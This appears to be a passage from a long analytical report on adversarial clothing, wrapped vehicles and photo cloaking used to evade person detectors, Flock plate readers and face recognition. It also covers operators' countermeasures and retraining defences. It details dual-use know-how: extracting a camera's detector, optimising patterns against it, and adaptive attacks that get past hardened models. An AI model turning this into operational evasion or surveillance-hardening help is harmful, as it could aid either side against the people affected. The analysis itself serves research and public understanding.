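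Independent testers lose more when they can't query commercial services. Researchers could have corrected the laboratory test without these services, but they needed Face++ and Rekognition to confirm that the corrected test predicts real results better. Without such checks, people might rely on a method that protects 72 per cent of photos in the laboratory but only 13 per cent in practice. That mistake would mainly hurt people trying to avoid recognition and help the operator.

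Microsoft says it restricts access to prevent misuse of face recognition, and keeping the service from people who want to identify strangers is a real benefit. Admitting approved researchers would preserve most of that benefit. Mao and colleagues told the companies about their tests and paid the normal fees, and AWS and Baidu confirmed that they had been told.

Limiting the number of queries would be a worse compromise. It would make trial-and-error optimisation harder, but an evader could still check a finished disguise with a handful of photos. A tester needs far more, since even 300 pairs left the error rate on Face++ uncertain by a factor of about seven.

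## What changes when evaders obtain the model inside the camera?

An evader who has the target camera's detector can optimise a pattern against it directly, instead of relying on transfer from another model. The American project noRecognition reportedly took a detector from cameras made by Flock Safety. In digital tests, its patterns hid people from the extracted detector 61.7 per cent of the time. But a working Flock camera still detected a car that the project had wrapped in a pattern, and failed to react only after the team had covered the windows as well.

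### Models on cameras and models on servers

Analytics software can run on a server that receives video from many cameras, or on a chip inside each camera, which is called edge deployment. Edge deployment avoids sending all the video over a network, but it puts a copy of the model in every device the vendor ships, whereas a model on a server stays on machines the vendor or operator controls.

Flock sells automatic licence plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their plates. They are now in thousands of American communities, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026). Police also use them to look for people. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) cites data reviewed by 404 Media that show at least hundreds of searches for specific people, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard".

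Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, started noRecognition in 2025, partly out of unease about cameras tracking people at a protest. It began as a small laboratory for defeating individual open-source detectors and became a system that generates patterns, tests them and learns from the failures. Swearingen presented the work in August 2026 at Black Hat and Def Con, two security conferences in Las Vegas. According to rawveg's summary, the trade publication Dark Reading reported that Swearingen had extracted models from real camera hardware. It also described failed designs, including shirts printed with text or dozens of human faces, that preceded the project's dense geometric patterns.

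### Eleven models and 31 million tests

Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests against eleven models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). The number of tests reflects how long the search ran, but it is weak evidence of how well the patterns work, because most of the tests were steps toward a better pattern.

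hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an article on an amateur radio site that uses another name for the project, lists the eleven models.

| Stage | Models |
|---|---|
| Person detectors | YOLOv8, YOLOv5, two versions of SSD, and the detector extracted from a camera |
| Face detectors | InsightFace, RetinaFace and two versions of MTCNN |
| Face recognizers | ArcFace and FaceNet |

Only five of the eleven models detect people, and several are closely related. The list includes no transformer person detector and no Faster R-CNN, the design on which other groups' clothing patterns did worst. A pattern that beat all eleven would still be untested on some of the hardest known targets.

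TechSpot reported that the project's patterns can defeat all eleven algorithms, but Swearingen does not claim that any single pattern defeats them all. "I have beat every model I have tested," Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East, and called defeating a single model a solved problem. The current goal is one pattern that works on many models at once.

The following invented figures show the difference. Each is the share of frames in which a pattern hides its wearer.

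| Pattern | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 85% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 50% |

Each detector here has a pattern that beats it at least 80 per cent of the time, but no single pattern succeeds more than 50 per cent of the time against each of the three. An evader who knows that the camera runs detector A can wear pattern 1. One who does not know would do better with pattern 4 and accept a lower success rate. By extracting the model from the right camera, an evader can learn which detector it runs and therefore which column to use when choosing a pattern.

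### How far to trust 61.7 per cent

According to hamradio.my, patterns covering a whole garment hid simulated people from the extracted detector in 148 of 240 evaluations (61.7 per cent). The rate against the open YOLOv5 model was 90 per cent, but the article gives no count for it. Both figures come from the project's own digital tests.

The project's controls, as the article describes them, are better than those in many of the academic papers. The project compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size and shape, tests it on people whose images were not used to optimise it, and records results from several angles and poses. It then subtracts the black garment's rate from the pattern's, so a pattern that hides 65 per cent of people scores 55 percentage points if the black garment hides 10 per cent.

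It is unclear whether 61.7 per cent is the rate before or after this subtraction, though a count of 148 evaluations suggests before. If a black garment also hid 10 per cent in this test, the pattern would account for about 52 percentage points.

If the 240 evaluations were independent, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 55 and 68 per cent, allowing for chance. The range is probably wider, because pictures of the same few people resemble one another.

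A search over millions of candidates also tends to pick patterns that scored well by chance. If a thousand patterns each truly hid people 55 per cent of the time, the best score among them after 240 independent evaluations each would be about 65 per cent. Testing on unseen people prevents this only if the project did not also use those people to choose its best pattern, which is unclear from the article.

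The article labels the extracted model a variant of YOLOv5, so the two detectors probably share much of their design. Even so, their results differ by 28 points, 61.7 against 90 per cent. If the project optimised a pattern directly against each model, the camera's version is harder to fool. If it made the patterns on other models, they transferred worse to the camera's version than to the public one. In either case, an evader who tested only on public YOLOv5 would have overestimated their chances against the camera.

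The difference grows over several frames. By the earlier rough calculation, which treats frames as independent, a pattern with a 90 per cent success rate would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row about 35 per cent of the time. At 61.7 per cent, the chance is under 1 per cent.

hamradio.my writes that attacking the camera's exact weights removes the gap between surrogate and target. That is correct, but the gap between simulation and cloth remains. The clothes by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues lost part of their effect on that step, although the researchers had the target models. The article itself lists folds in the fabric and distance from the camera as unsolved difficulties, and it gives no result for printed garments on the extracted detector.

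### The Toyota and the Flock camera

In the first public test on a working camera, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes car videos, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera during Def Con. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. TechSpot reported this on 10 August, weeks before Donut Media released its video. According to the headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), Flock's cameras "Couldn't Tell It Was A Car".

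Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, published in early September, describes a video test in three stages. With no wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence. With the body wrapped, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team then covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view, and the camera did not trigger.

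Swearingen's early statement was therefore true of only one arrangement, which was unsafe to drive. A few outlets had been more cautious. The summary of Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, mentions significant gaps between simulation and real use. But on 10 September, after the video had appeared, Cybercrime Magazine (2026) was still repeating the August claim that the patterns stop common cameras from detecting whatever they cover.

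Wrapping the body failed even though the project had a detector from the same make of camera. hamradio.my describes the extracted model as a person detector, so the camera may recognize cars with a different model, or at least with different outputs of the same one. The wrap could also have failed because, according to Carscoops, Flock's cameras use details such as the wheels and the car's heat signature. A printed pattern on the doors does not change the wheels, and it was not designed to change the heat.

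In slides, Swearingen called a camera "just a parser", a program that turns raw input into structured data, and added that attackers can exploit any parser whose input they control. Swearingen compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in text that a program expects to be harmless. The comparison explains why such attacks are possible, but it overstates the evader's control. Someone typing into a web form controls the whole input, whereas wrapping a car changes only its painted surfaces and leaves the wheels, windows, road, light and viewing angle as they were.

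Carscoops also mentions no run with the body and windows covered in plain black, the control that the project uses in its simulations. Without that control, it is unclear whether the camera failed because of the pattern or because a car without visible windows looks less like a car. In the face recognition tests, hiding the eyes and the bridge of the nose worked without any computed pattern, and vehicle detectors may rely on windows in a similar way. Carscoops also doesn't report how many times the car passed the camera in each arrangement. If the camera missed the fully wrapped car only half the time, a single pass would have had a 50% chance of looking like a success.

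The camera's high threshold made evasion easier. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photo only if it detects a car with at least 75 per cent confidence, so an evader has to lower a score of 0.90 by just over 0.15. Most of the clothing studies used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6. If Flock lowered its threshold to 0.50, the score would have to fall by more than 0.40. The camera would then save more photos of things that are not vehicles, but a plate reader can discard those more easily than a police officer can dismiss a false alarm.

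A wrap has to stop the camera from triggering, because the number plate can be read in any photo the camera takes. The project leaves the plate bare because obscuring it is illegal, as Bitdefender points out. The camera may still misread the plate. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. A driver cannot rely on such errors, and they can lead police to stop the wrong car.

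If the trigger does fail, however, a Flock camera that saves pictures only when its detector reacts may keep no picture of the car, leaving the operator nothing to look at later or run through a better model. A shirt at Kottbusser Tor could not give an evader this advantage.

### Who can do this, and to which systems

Extracting the model requires a camera of the right type and the skill to get at its software. Few people have both, but one person's work can serve many others. noRecognition's buyers don't need a model, because the project did the optimising for them. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to its crowdfunding campaign, which had asked for $5,000.

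How much an outsider can learn depends on where the model runs.

| System | Where the model runs | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on sale in shops | On the camera or the maker's servers | A test of a finished garment |
| Flock camera | The trigger on the camera, wider searches probably on servers | The trigger model, by extraction |
| Cloud image service | The vendor's servers | Answers to uploaded photos |
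| Police face search | Servers of the police or the vendor | Usually nothing |

For the first row, nobody needs to extract anything. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested clothing from five makers, and glasses from a sixth, on a shop-bought camera. Such a test shows whether a garment works on that camera, but it gives less guidance for improving the design than a model's gradient would.

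The project's results apply much less directly to face search. Before the Black Hat talk, Price wrote in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year* that Swearingen tests patterns against the same model architectures used by Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, and in Axon's body cameras and Palantir's systems. Vendors who train the same architecture on different pictures get different models, and in the face paint test such models differed in how often they matched painted faces. Using a pattern that beats a public ArcFace model against Clearview's model is therefore only a transfer attack.

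Price also points out that each stage of face recognition has its own weaknesses, and a failure at any of them can prevent a match. This helps the evader less if the stages are independent. A face detector that searches the whole picture can find the wearer's face even when the person detector has missed the body, and a T-shirt leaves the face uncovered. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen, treats person detection and face detection as different problems for that reason.

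When police search Flock's network for someone in an orange vest and a construction hat, software also has to match that description to stored pictures. This software is probably separate from the detector that triggers the camera. A pedestrian whose shirt defeats the detector could still appear in a photo that a passing car triggered, and a dense geometric print on the shirt might then make the pedestrian unusually easy to search for.

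More kinds of camera may join the network. Flock had proposed using 350,000 dashcams in Uber and Lyft cars to scan vehicles across the country, according to Bitdefender. A dashcam films cars from a different height and angle and may run a different model, so a wrap made for roadside cameras might not transfer to it.

Some evasion products do not depend on access to the camera's model. Blaze News describes an individually computed pattern for number plates. Its designer, Harari, has not tested it on a real Flock camera but expects it to work across different hardware and plate detectors. Physical barriers need no model either, and *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) lists them alongside generated patterns among the methods people are trying.

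### How long an extracted model stays useful

If the vendor retrains the detector and sends the new version to its cameras, the evader's extracted copy becomes a surrogate again, though probably a very good one. In the linear example above, a pattern made with the target's own weights lowers the detector's score by 1.00, and the evader needs a reduction of 0.60. If the updated detector had a similarity of 0.8 to the old one, the reduction would be 0.80, which is still enough. The pattern would fail only if the similarity fell below 0.60. Minor updates may therefore change little, but a switch to a different design, such as a transformer, could make the copy nearly useless.

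Vendors can update thousands of cameras at once, whereas a printed pattern stays as it is. Someone with a camera of the same type might obtain the new version, but a person who bought a hoodie with the pattern on it could not. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab, describes the same problem with the striped paint on Russian military vehicles in Ukraine. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the university, expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life" because the other side can retrain its classifier.

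Whether Flock has updated its detector in response is unknown. Neither TechSpot nor Carscoops quotes a reply from the company.

Swearingen tries to delay such a response by keeping the strongest patterns off the internet, so that camera companies cannot train on them. The clothing also limits what companies can learn, because only 50 of each item are made and each one has a pattern generated for a single person. A vendor that bought one shirt would learn about one pattern, although training on a few patterns might also protect against others that exploit the same weakness.

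Keeping a pattern secret has a drawback for the people it should help, because nobody outside the project can check how well the pattern works. The secrecy also lasts only until somebody wears the pattern in public, where cameras can film it.

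## Can operators turn their footage into a defence?

When someone wears a pattern in public, the operator's cameras film it, but the footage can't improve the detector until somebody finds the missed person in it, marks where they were, and gets the images to whoever trains the model. The vendor then has to retrain the model and install the new version. Finding the missed person is usually the hardest step, because the detector raised no alert for them.

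Retraining works well in published experiments, mostly with patterns that researchers generated themselves rather than surveillance video. In one physical test, a hardened detector missed people in only 5 per cent of frames when they wore clothes designed to fool the ordinary version. When the designers also had the hardened version to work with, the detector missed people in 65 to 77 per cent of frames.

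### Finding the people the detector missed

A broken track is one sign that the detector missed someone. Most patterns fail now and then, so the software may detect a wearer in the middle of a square, lose them and find them again. People normally enter and leave at the edge of the picture or through a door, so a program can list the tracks that begin or end anywhere else. The printed outfit by Zhou and colleagues would often have left such tracks, since YOLOv3 found its wearer at least once in most clips. Pillars, buses and crowds also break tracks, so most entries on the list would have innocent causes. The list would not include a wearer whom the detector never finds.

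A second detector can find that wearer. The live model has to keep up with the video, but the operator can rerun a recording overnight through a larger or different model and list the people only that model detects. Even a bigger model from the same family may be enough, since the Thys patch was much less effective against the largest YOLOv5 than against the smallest. The method fails if the pattern also works against the second model.

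Some checks are too slow to run live. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) timed nine defences, most of which find adversarial patches in an image and remove them before the image reaches the detector. PAD, one of the most effective, needs about 30 seconds per image. It would take about two years to check one day of footage from a camera recording 25 frames a second, but only 12 hours if it checked one frame a minute. NutNet, which was slightly more effective on average, needs 71 milliseconds per image.

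Operators can also compare the outputs of detectors that look for different things. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) applies this to T-shirts printed with a face, which someone could wear to impersonate another person at an automatic border gate. The program compares the vertical position of the lowest face detected in the picture with the top of the highest box drawn around a person. A printed face is on the chest, so it is further below the top of the box than a real face. The check separated 1,608 pictures of printed shirts from 152 ordinary pictures without error.

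An operator could adapt this idea to patterned clothing, because a face with no person box around it probably belongs to somebody the person detector missed. The program by Ibsen and colleagues doesn't use this cue, since it returns no result when either detector finds nothing. It also assumes that only one person is in view. That assumption suits a border gate but not a public square, where many faces are too small for the software or turned away from the camera.

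Thermal cameras register body heat instead of printed colours, so an ordinary patterned shirt should not hide anyone from them. However, the operator would need a second set of cameras, and clothes that fool systems using both kinds of camera already exist.

Human reviewers are the most reliable check, but they would have a great deal of video to watch.

### Six misses among a thousand

Suppose 50,000 people cross a square each day and the detector misses 2 per cent of them, about 1,000, for the whole crossing. If ten people wear the same adversarial print, and it hides them for the whole crossing 60 per cent of the time, the print adds about six misses a day.

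The daily total would not reveal the six extra misses. Chance alone would move the total up or down by about 31 on a typical day (the square root of 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), about five times as much. The operator would need about 110 days of counts before the excess was twice as large as the chance variation, and rain or dark winter evenings would change the total by far more in that time.

Reviewing everyone is also impractical, since 50,000 people at five seconds each would take 69 hours a day. A random daily sample of 500 would take under an hour but would include one of the six hidden wearers only about once every 17 days.

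A second detector makes the job manageable. If it finds 700 of the 1,000 people whom the live detector ordinarily misses, and four of the six hidden wearers, a reviewer could check those 704 pictures in about an hour. A program that groups people by clothing would make the print stand out even more.

| Clothing | Found by the live detector | Found only by the second detector | Share missed live |
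|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 48,990 | 700 | 1.4% |
| The print | 4 | 4 | 50% |

If the print had no effect, four or more misses among eight wearers would occur by chance about once in 400,000 days. That is rare enough for an operator to notice even when comparing thousands of kinds of clothing, and after a week there would be 28 misses among 56 sightings. The print is distinctive and repeated, which makes it easy to find in the footage and easy to recognise on a shop website.

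People under umbrellas, in wheelchairs or carrying large boxes may also have high miss rates, so a reviewer has to work out why each group is on the list. These cases still help the operator by showing where the detector needs ordinary improvement.

The method depends on seeing the same pattern repeatedly. noRecognition generates a separate pattern for each person, so its customers would not form a group of identical prints. If ten people each wore a different pattern once, the operator would see only single misses, like the thousand that happen every day. It could still find one person who crossed the square daily in the same shirt, because that shirt would produce about 12 misses in 20 days instead of the expected 0.4. It might also group all dense geometric prints together, but the many ordinary shirts in that group would dilute the effect.

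Once a reviewer has found the pictures, labelling them is simple because the reviewer only has to confirm the box the second detector drew. Skipping the review can make the new model worse, because a detector learns that no person is present in any unlabelled part of a training picture. If a vendor trained on street video and used the live detector's boxes as labels, every wearer that detector missed would count as background, and the new model would learn to miss people wearing the print even more reliably.

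### Who may train on the footage

Flock's contracts give it wide rights over customers' data. One with the City of Everett lets Flock anonymise the data and use it for purposes that include "the training of machine learning algorithms", and this right never expires. Fortune's *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles inspector general found the same wording in one of the police department's agreements. In July the department said it was renegotiating with Flock over who owns the data.

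Anonymised images can still be useful for training a person detector. Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025) defines anonymised data as customer data permanently stripped of identifying details. Blurring the faces would leave the clothing visible for the detector to learn from. But a clothing print made for a single buyer might itself identify that person, and if Flock removed the print, the detector would lose the part of the image worth learning from.

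Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union reports that Flock's standard terms of 16 February 2026 added a perpetual right to use customer data to "support and improve" its services, even after a city ends its contract. The terms also let Flock control how, and in what format, customers access their data. According to the website HaveIBeenFlocked, which Stanley cites, customers seem to receive low-resolution copies without time stamps. If so, a police force would struggle to search its own pictures for what the system missed, while Flock would have better copies.

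Flock Safety's *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update* disputes that such changes affect core rights and says that customers own and control their data. The company revised its standard terms again in August. In *Building on Trust*, Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, wrote that the company has never sold customer data and that the revision does not alter contracts that cities negotiated individually. Haley's list of changes does not mention model training. How Flock may use a picture therefore still depends on the contract signed by the city that took it.

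The legal right to train on footage is of little use if nobody keeps the relevant pictures. A Flock camera may not have saved any pictures of someone who evaded it. According to a Flock Safety information sheet published by Westfield, Indiana, Flock also deletes all data after 30 days by default, so somebody would have to find the misses before then. At Kottbusser Tor the misses are at least recorded, and Berlin's police law lets the force share them for training. But the police would first have to look for them and then send them to Adesso or its supplier.

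### Training without footage

A vendor can avoid most of these steps by making the patterns itself. Weckert trained the Digital Camouflage pattern with open-source software that Hu and colleagues released with their 2022 texture. A vendor could run the same code, produce hundreds of similar patterns and paste them onto photographs of people whose positions it already knows, so every picture would be correctly labelled from the start. The vendor could also buy the shirt and film it.

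Generated patterns can also be more varied than footage. In the example, a month of video would give the operator about 180 missed crossings, all with the same print. Zheng and colleagues found that a defence trained on a narrow range of patches may overfit, handling those patches well and others badly. Their public data set has 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors.

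Footage would be more valuable for testing. It shows which patterns people actually wear and how those patterns look from the camera's height, in its lighting and after video compression. An operator could keep those images out of training and use them to check whether a new version of the software detects the people the old one missed.

Some research data are not available to vendors. Hochschule Darmstadt gives researchers access on request to its *T-shirt Face Presentation Attack (TFPA) database*, which contains the printed shirts that Ibsen and colleagues tested, but prohibits commercial use.

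### Known patterns and new ones

Ad-YOLO, described by Ji, Feng and colleagues in *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), was an early attempt at retraining with patches. They added a "patch" category to YOLOv2 so that the detector could find the patch and the person at the same time. To vary the training patches, they attacked the detector, retrained it on the resulting patches, attacked the new version, and repeated this until they had four models and 200 patches. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of the patches and kept 40 for testing.

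Patches made against YOLOv2 cut its average precision (AP) for people from 88.1 to 33.9. When Ji and colleagues made new patches against Ad-YOLO, the defended detector, its AP fell only from 86.9 to 80.3. Without an attack, Ad-YOLO's AP was 1.2 points lower than YOLOv2's. In new scenes, Ad-YOLO's AP was 78.7 with patches from its training set and 77.8 with 40 patches that were not in that set.

Unseen patches therefore seemed almost no harder than known ones, but this test was too easy. The 200 patches came from only 20 attack runs, ten from each, so the 40 test patches may have closely resembled the others. The white-box test was probably weak too, because patches made specifically against Ad-YOLO did slightly less damage than the 40 older patches, and a thorough attack should have done more.

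Later tests were much less favourable. Zheng and colleagues tried Ad-YOLO on two designs from 2020 that it had not trained on, and its AP was only 18 and 8. They then retrained it on their larger data set, along with SAC and NAPGuard, two defences that search the image for patches and remove them. The table shows the detectors' average AP for five attack methods in that data set and for the two 2020 designs, which were not in it.

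| Defence | Known methods, before | Known methods, after | New methods, before | New methods, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61 | 74 | 19 | 68 |
| Ad-YOLO | 68 | 74 | 13 | 30 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 86 | 51 | 72 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1 points, with gains of about 10 points on known methods and 29 on new ones. The defences improved more on the new methods because they had been so bad at them, and they still scored 21 points lower on those than on known methods, on average. Ad-YOLO remained poor even after retraining, with an AP of 22 on one of the two designs.

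These tests used square patches on digital images. Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches in 540 frames, and most defences that did well on the digital images also did well on the photographs. PAD was an exception, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. The researchers left tests of printed clothes to future work.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to protect detectors against whole adversarial garments without training on any. The method adds two kinds of attack to each of its training pictures, which were 118,287 public photographs of everyday objects. It places a patch at a random position on some of the objects, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds noise to the whole picture, too faint for people to notice.

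They then used full access to each finished model to make new attacks against it. The table shows the AP of Faster R-CNN against a patch made by the Thys method and against two clothing textures. Hu and colleagues designed one texture to repeat across a garment (2022) and the other to look like ordinary camouflage (2023).

| Training or defence | Photos without attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
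|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO's method | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT raised AP from nearly zero to between 56 and 60 on kinds of clothing absent from its training, but lowered it by 0.8 points on ordinary photographs. Ad-YOLO's method barely raised AP on the same clothing and lowered it by 6 points on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues had to rebuild that method on Faster R-CNN, so the original might do somewhat better.

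The combination of patches and noise mattered, since a model trained only with patches scored below 2 on both textures. Larger training patches did not solve this, and very large ones made the model worse against every attack, perhaps because they destroyed too much of the picture for the model to learn from. An operator who simply trained on pictures of people in full adversarial outfits might have the same problem.

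PBCAT's benefit varied with the detector. DN-DETR, a transformer, improved from 0.3 to only 16.8 on the repeating texture, though it reached 56.8 on the camouflage. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained backbone, and nobody has published one for current YOLO models. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO too, but a vendor would have to train the backbone first. PBCAT itself took 44 hours on eight graphics cards for Faster R-CNN, so computing time is unlikely to be a vendor's main obstacle.

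Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Chinese technology company Huawei, so at least one large company has taken part in this kind of research. The researchers trained on public photographs and computed patterns, not on garments that evaders had worn. The paper describes no product that uses the method.

Software that detects face disguises also struggles with new kinds of attack. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) took software trained on ten other kinds of face attack, including masks and printed photos, and tested it on T-shirts with faces. At the setting where it missed attacks as often as it rejected genuine faces, both error rates were 24 to 26 per cent. A method trained without any attacks, which combined depth measurements with a model of normal faces, lowered this to 12.5 per cent. Even so, it would have rejected about 19 per cent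 of genuine faces if set to catch 95 per cent of the shirts. The position check from 2026 did far better on the same shirts, also without learning what any attack looks like.

### Is retraining worth the cost?

A small loss of accuracy on ordinary people can outweigh the benefit of retraining. In the invented example, the print hides six people a day. If retraining raised the ordinary miss rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, the detector would miss 50 more people a day and find at most six it had been missing. Even if it found all six, the operator would break even only if the ordinary miss rate rose by no more than 0.012 percentage points. PBCAT's loss of 0.8 AP points cannot be used in this calculation because AP does not convert directly into a miss rate.

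The operator may still value finding the six more than finding the 50, since people who hide deliberately may interest the police more than people the software misses by accident. It could also leave the live detector unchanged and run the hardened model as a second detector, only on recordings.

Retraining need not reduce ordinary accuracy. On Li and colleagues' computer-generated scenes, PBCAT raised AP for people in clothes without an attack from 86.4 to 92.5. A vendor that also trained on the thousand ordinary misses a day might gain more accuracy from them than it lost by defending against patterns. Defences that filter the image instead of retraining the model vary in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy. In the same tests, NAPGuard reduced AP on ordinary photographs by 0.1 points, while a defence that adds a computed frame around the image reduced it by 27 points.

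A vendor has little commercial reason to act over six people a day. Face masks were a much more pressing problem for vendors of face recognizers because millions of people wore them. Patterned shirts may not get similar attention until they become common or bring a vendor bad press.

### When the evader has the hardened detector

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defences. The researchers started from a weakness in earlier evaluations, which mostly used small patches. One defence, FNC, limits unusually strong signals inside the detector, and it protected Faster R-CNN well against patches of the usual size. FNC no longer helped when the researchers made the patches 1.5 times as long on each side and optimised them against the defended model. Enlarging the pattern also gets past a defence in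 the linear example above.

To cover a larger area, the researchers then made a shirt and trousers. They optimised a single texture against three models to which they had full access: an ordinary Faster R-CNN, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. They did not optimise it against the other seven defences, but each of those protected the same Faster R-CNN, whose weights they had. An evader at Kottbusser Tor does not have access to the detector or the defence.

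Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed them, alongside the share for clothes made against the ordinary detector alone.

| Defence | Clothes made against the ordinary detector | Clothes made against all three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD (filters areas with unusual detail) | 25% | 70% |
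| LGS (smooths sharp changes in colour) | 28% | 83% |
| UDF (adds a frame around the image) | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi (fills in areas with unusual detail) | 79% | 88% |
| APE (limits unusual signals in suspect areas) | 92% | 95% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |
| SAC and NAPGuard (find and remove patches) | 96% | 96% |

The first column of results is closer to the position of most evaders, who have only ordinary surrogate models. Adversarial training almost completely defeated clothes designed against those surrogates, although the hardened model had been trained only on faint noise, not on adversarial patches or garments. When the researchers added the hardened model to their surrogates, the clothes hid the wearer in 65 per cent of frames, and clothes designed against it alone did so in 77 per cent. Extracting the model from a camera could therefore help an evader far more after the vendor hardens it than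 before.

SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same miss rates as the undefended detector for all four outfits the researchers made. Both defences were trained to find patches and apparently did not recognise any of the clothing as one. A vendor that tested such a defence only on patches could greatly overestimate how well it works.

The researchers give no physical results for plain clothes, so some of the misses may have had other causes. This matters less for the adversarially trained model, since its 5 per cent already includes any ordinary misses.

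Clothes optimised against a hardened detector also work less well against other versions. Those made against the adversarially trained detector alone hid the wearer from the ordinary detector in only 68 per cent of frames and from the FNC version in 47 per cent. An evader who does not know whether the vendor has hardened its detector has to guess which version to target or, like these researchers, optimise against several at once.

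PBCAT might do better than the hardened model in this test, but largely the same research group developed both the clothes and PBCAT and has not published a test of one against the other. In digital tests, the noise-trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 30 to 40 with the two textures that Li and colleagues used, but only 6 with the texture that the clothing researchers optimised against it. These tests are not directly comparable, because the clothing researchers used smaller images and let their texture take any colours and shapes. Still, PBCAT's scores of 56 to 60 would probably fall against a texture of that kind.

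Attacks may also transfer better between hardened person detectors, as they did between the hardened classifiers discussed above. When Li and colleagues made patches against one PBCAT-trained detector and tried them on others with different designs, those detectors had an AP of 60 to 83. Patches made against an ordinary Faster R-CNN left the PBCAT version with an AP of 86 to 91. Hardened surrogates therefore seem to help the evader, although the attacks differed and the patches were small. An operator could remove some of that help by keeping the training method secret, but Li and colleagues' code is public.

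Camera position also affects the result. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the clothes made against all three models hid the wearer in over 80 per cent of frames whatever the defence. Averaged over all angles, the clothes became less effective with distance against every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. The adversarially trained model probably did worse at a distance because it was poor at detecting small figures. An operator with several cameras around a square will often get a side view of the same person within seconds, without retraining a model.

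## What happened when face recognition met cloaked photos and face masks?

Starting in 2020, face recognition developers had to deal with both cloaked photos and face masks on a large scale. Fawkes, a program that cloaks people's photos by slightly changing them before they post them so that recognizers learn the wrong face, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Researchers then trained a recognizer on the output of Fawkes and a similar tool, and it identified protected people about as reliably as it identified everybody else. By November 2020, some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten.

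### How cloaking works

Cloaking changes the stored photos, whereas makeup and clothing change what the camera captures. Companies such as Clearview AI collect named photos from the web and store an embedding of each face. If cloaking makes those embeddings wrong, the software will probably match a person's bare face to somebody else when they walk past a camera.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described the method. The program first looks for a stranger whose face is very unlike the user's, according to a surrogate recognizer. For each photo *x* of the user it then searches for the change δ that makes

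distance( f(x + δ), f(x_T) )

as small as possible, where x_T is a photo of the stranger and f is the surrogate. A limit on how different the photo may look keeps the change almost invisible. In the paper's illustration, photos of Gwyneth Paltrow still look like her, but their embeddings resemble Patrick Dempsey's.

The user does not know which recognizer the company runs, so a cloak has to work on recognizers other than the surrogate used to make it. Cloaks made on ordinary surrogates lost much of their effect on other recognizers. When the surrogates were adversarially trained, the other recognizers misidentified at least 95 per cent of the user's new photos. Shan and colleagues also tested cloaks on three commercial services, and the table shows how often each failed to recognize the person.

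| Service | Cloak from ordinary surrogate | Cloak from hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

These figures come from one co-author, who uploaded 50 cloaked photos and tested 32 others, so they are weak evidence of how well Fawkes protects other people.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) tested cloaking on a much larger scale. Its tool pushes a photo's embedding away from the original without choosing a stranger to imitate. It uses four surrogates at once, includes the steps that find and align the face, and checks that the change still works when the photo is blurred. With all four surrogates, four unseen recognizers found the right person among their 50 best matches in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 46 per cent when the tool used any one surrogate alone.

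Cherepanova and colleagues then cloaked the stored photos of 100 celebrities in a database of 530 and searched for them with unaltered photos. The database used on Amazon also contained photos of strangers. The table shows how often the services found the right person.

| Service and measure | Unaltered photos stored | Fawkes photos stored | LowKey photos stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
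| Amazon, among 50 best | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
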